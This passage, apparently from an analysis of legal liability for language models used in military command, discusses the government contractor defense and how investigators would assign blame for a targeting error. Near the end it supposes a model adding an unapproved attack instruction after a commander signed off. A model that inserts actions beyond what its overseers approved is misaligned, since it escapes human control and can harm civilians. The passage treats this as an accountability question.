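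Suppliers may be hard to sue. In the United States, the government contractor defense can protect a company if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the company warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not. It is unclear how a court would apply this defense to a language model, since nobody can write a precise specification of how it should interpret every order. A court could more easily judge whether a certified checker met its specification, because that specification is exact.

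Often, several people will have contributed to the error. The commander may have written an ambiguous sentence, a staff officer may have loaded a map without the clinic, the supplier may have changed the model, or an official may have approved it after too few tests. To find out which of these happened, investigators need the exact prompt, the model's version, the plan, the backbrief and a record of who approved what and when. If the backbrief listed "attack any vehicle that approaches at speed" and the commander approved it, much of the blame lies with the commander. If the model added that line after the approval, investigators should ask why the system allowed an unapproved attack.
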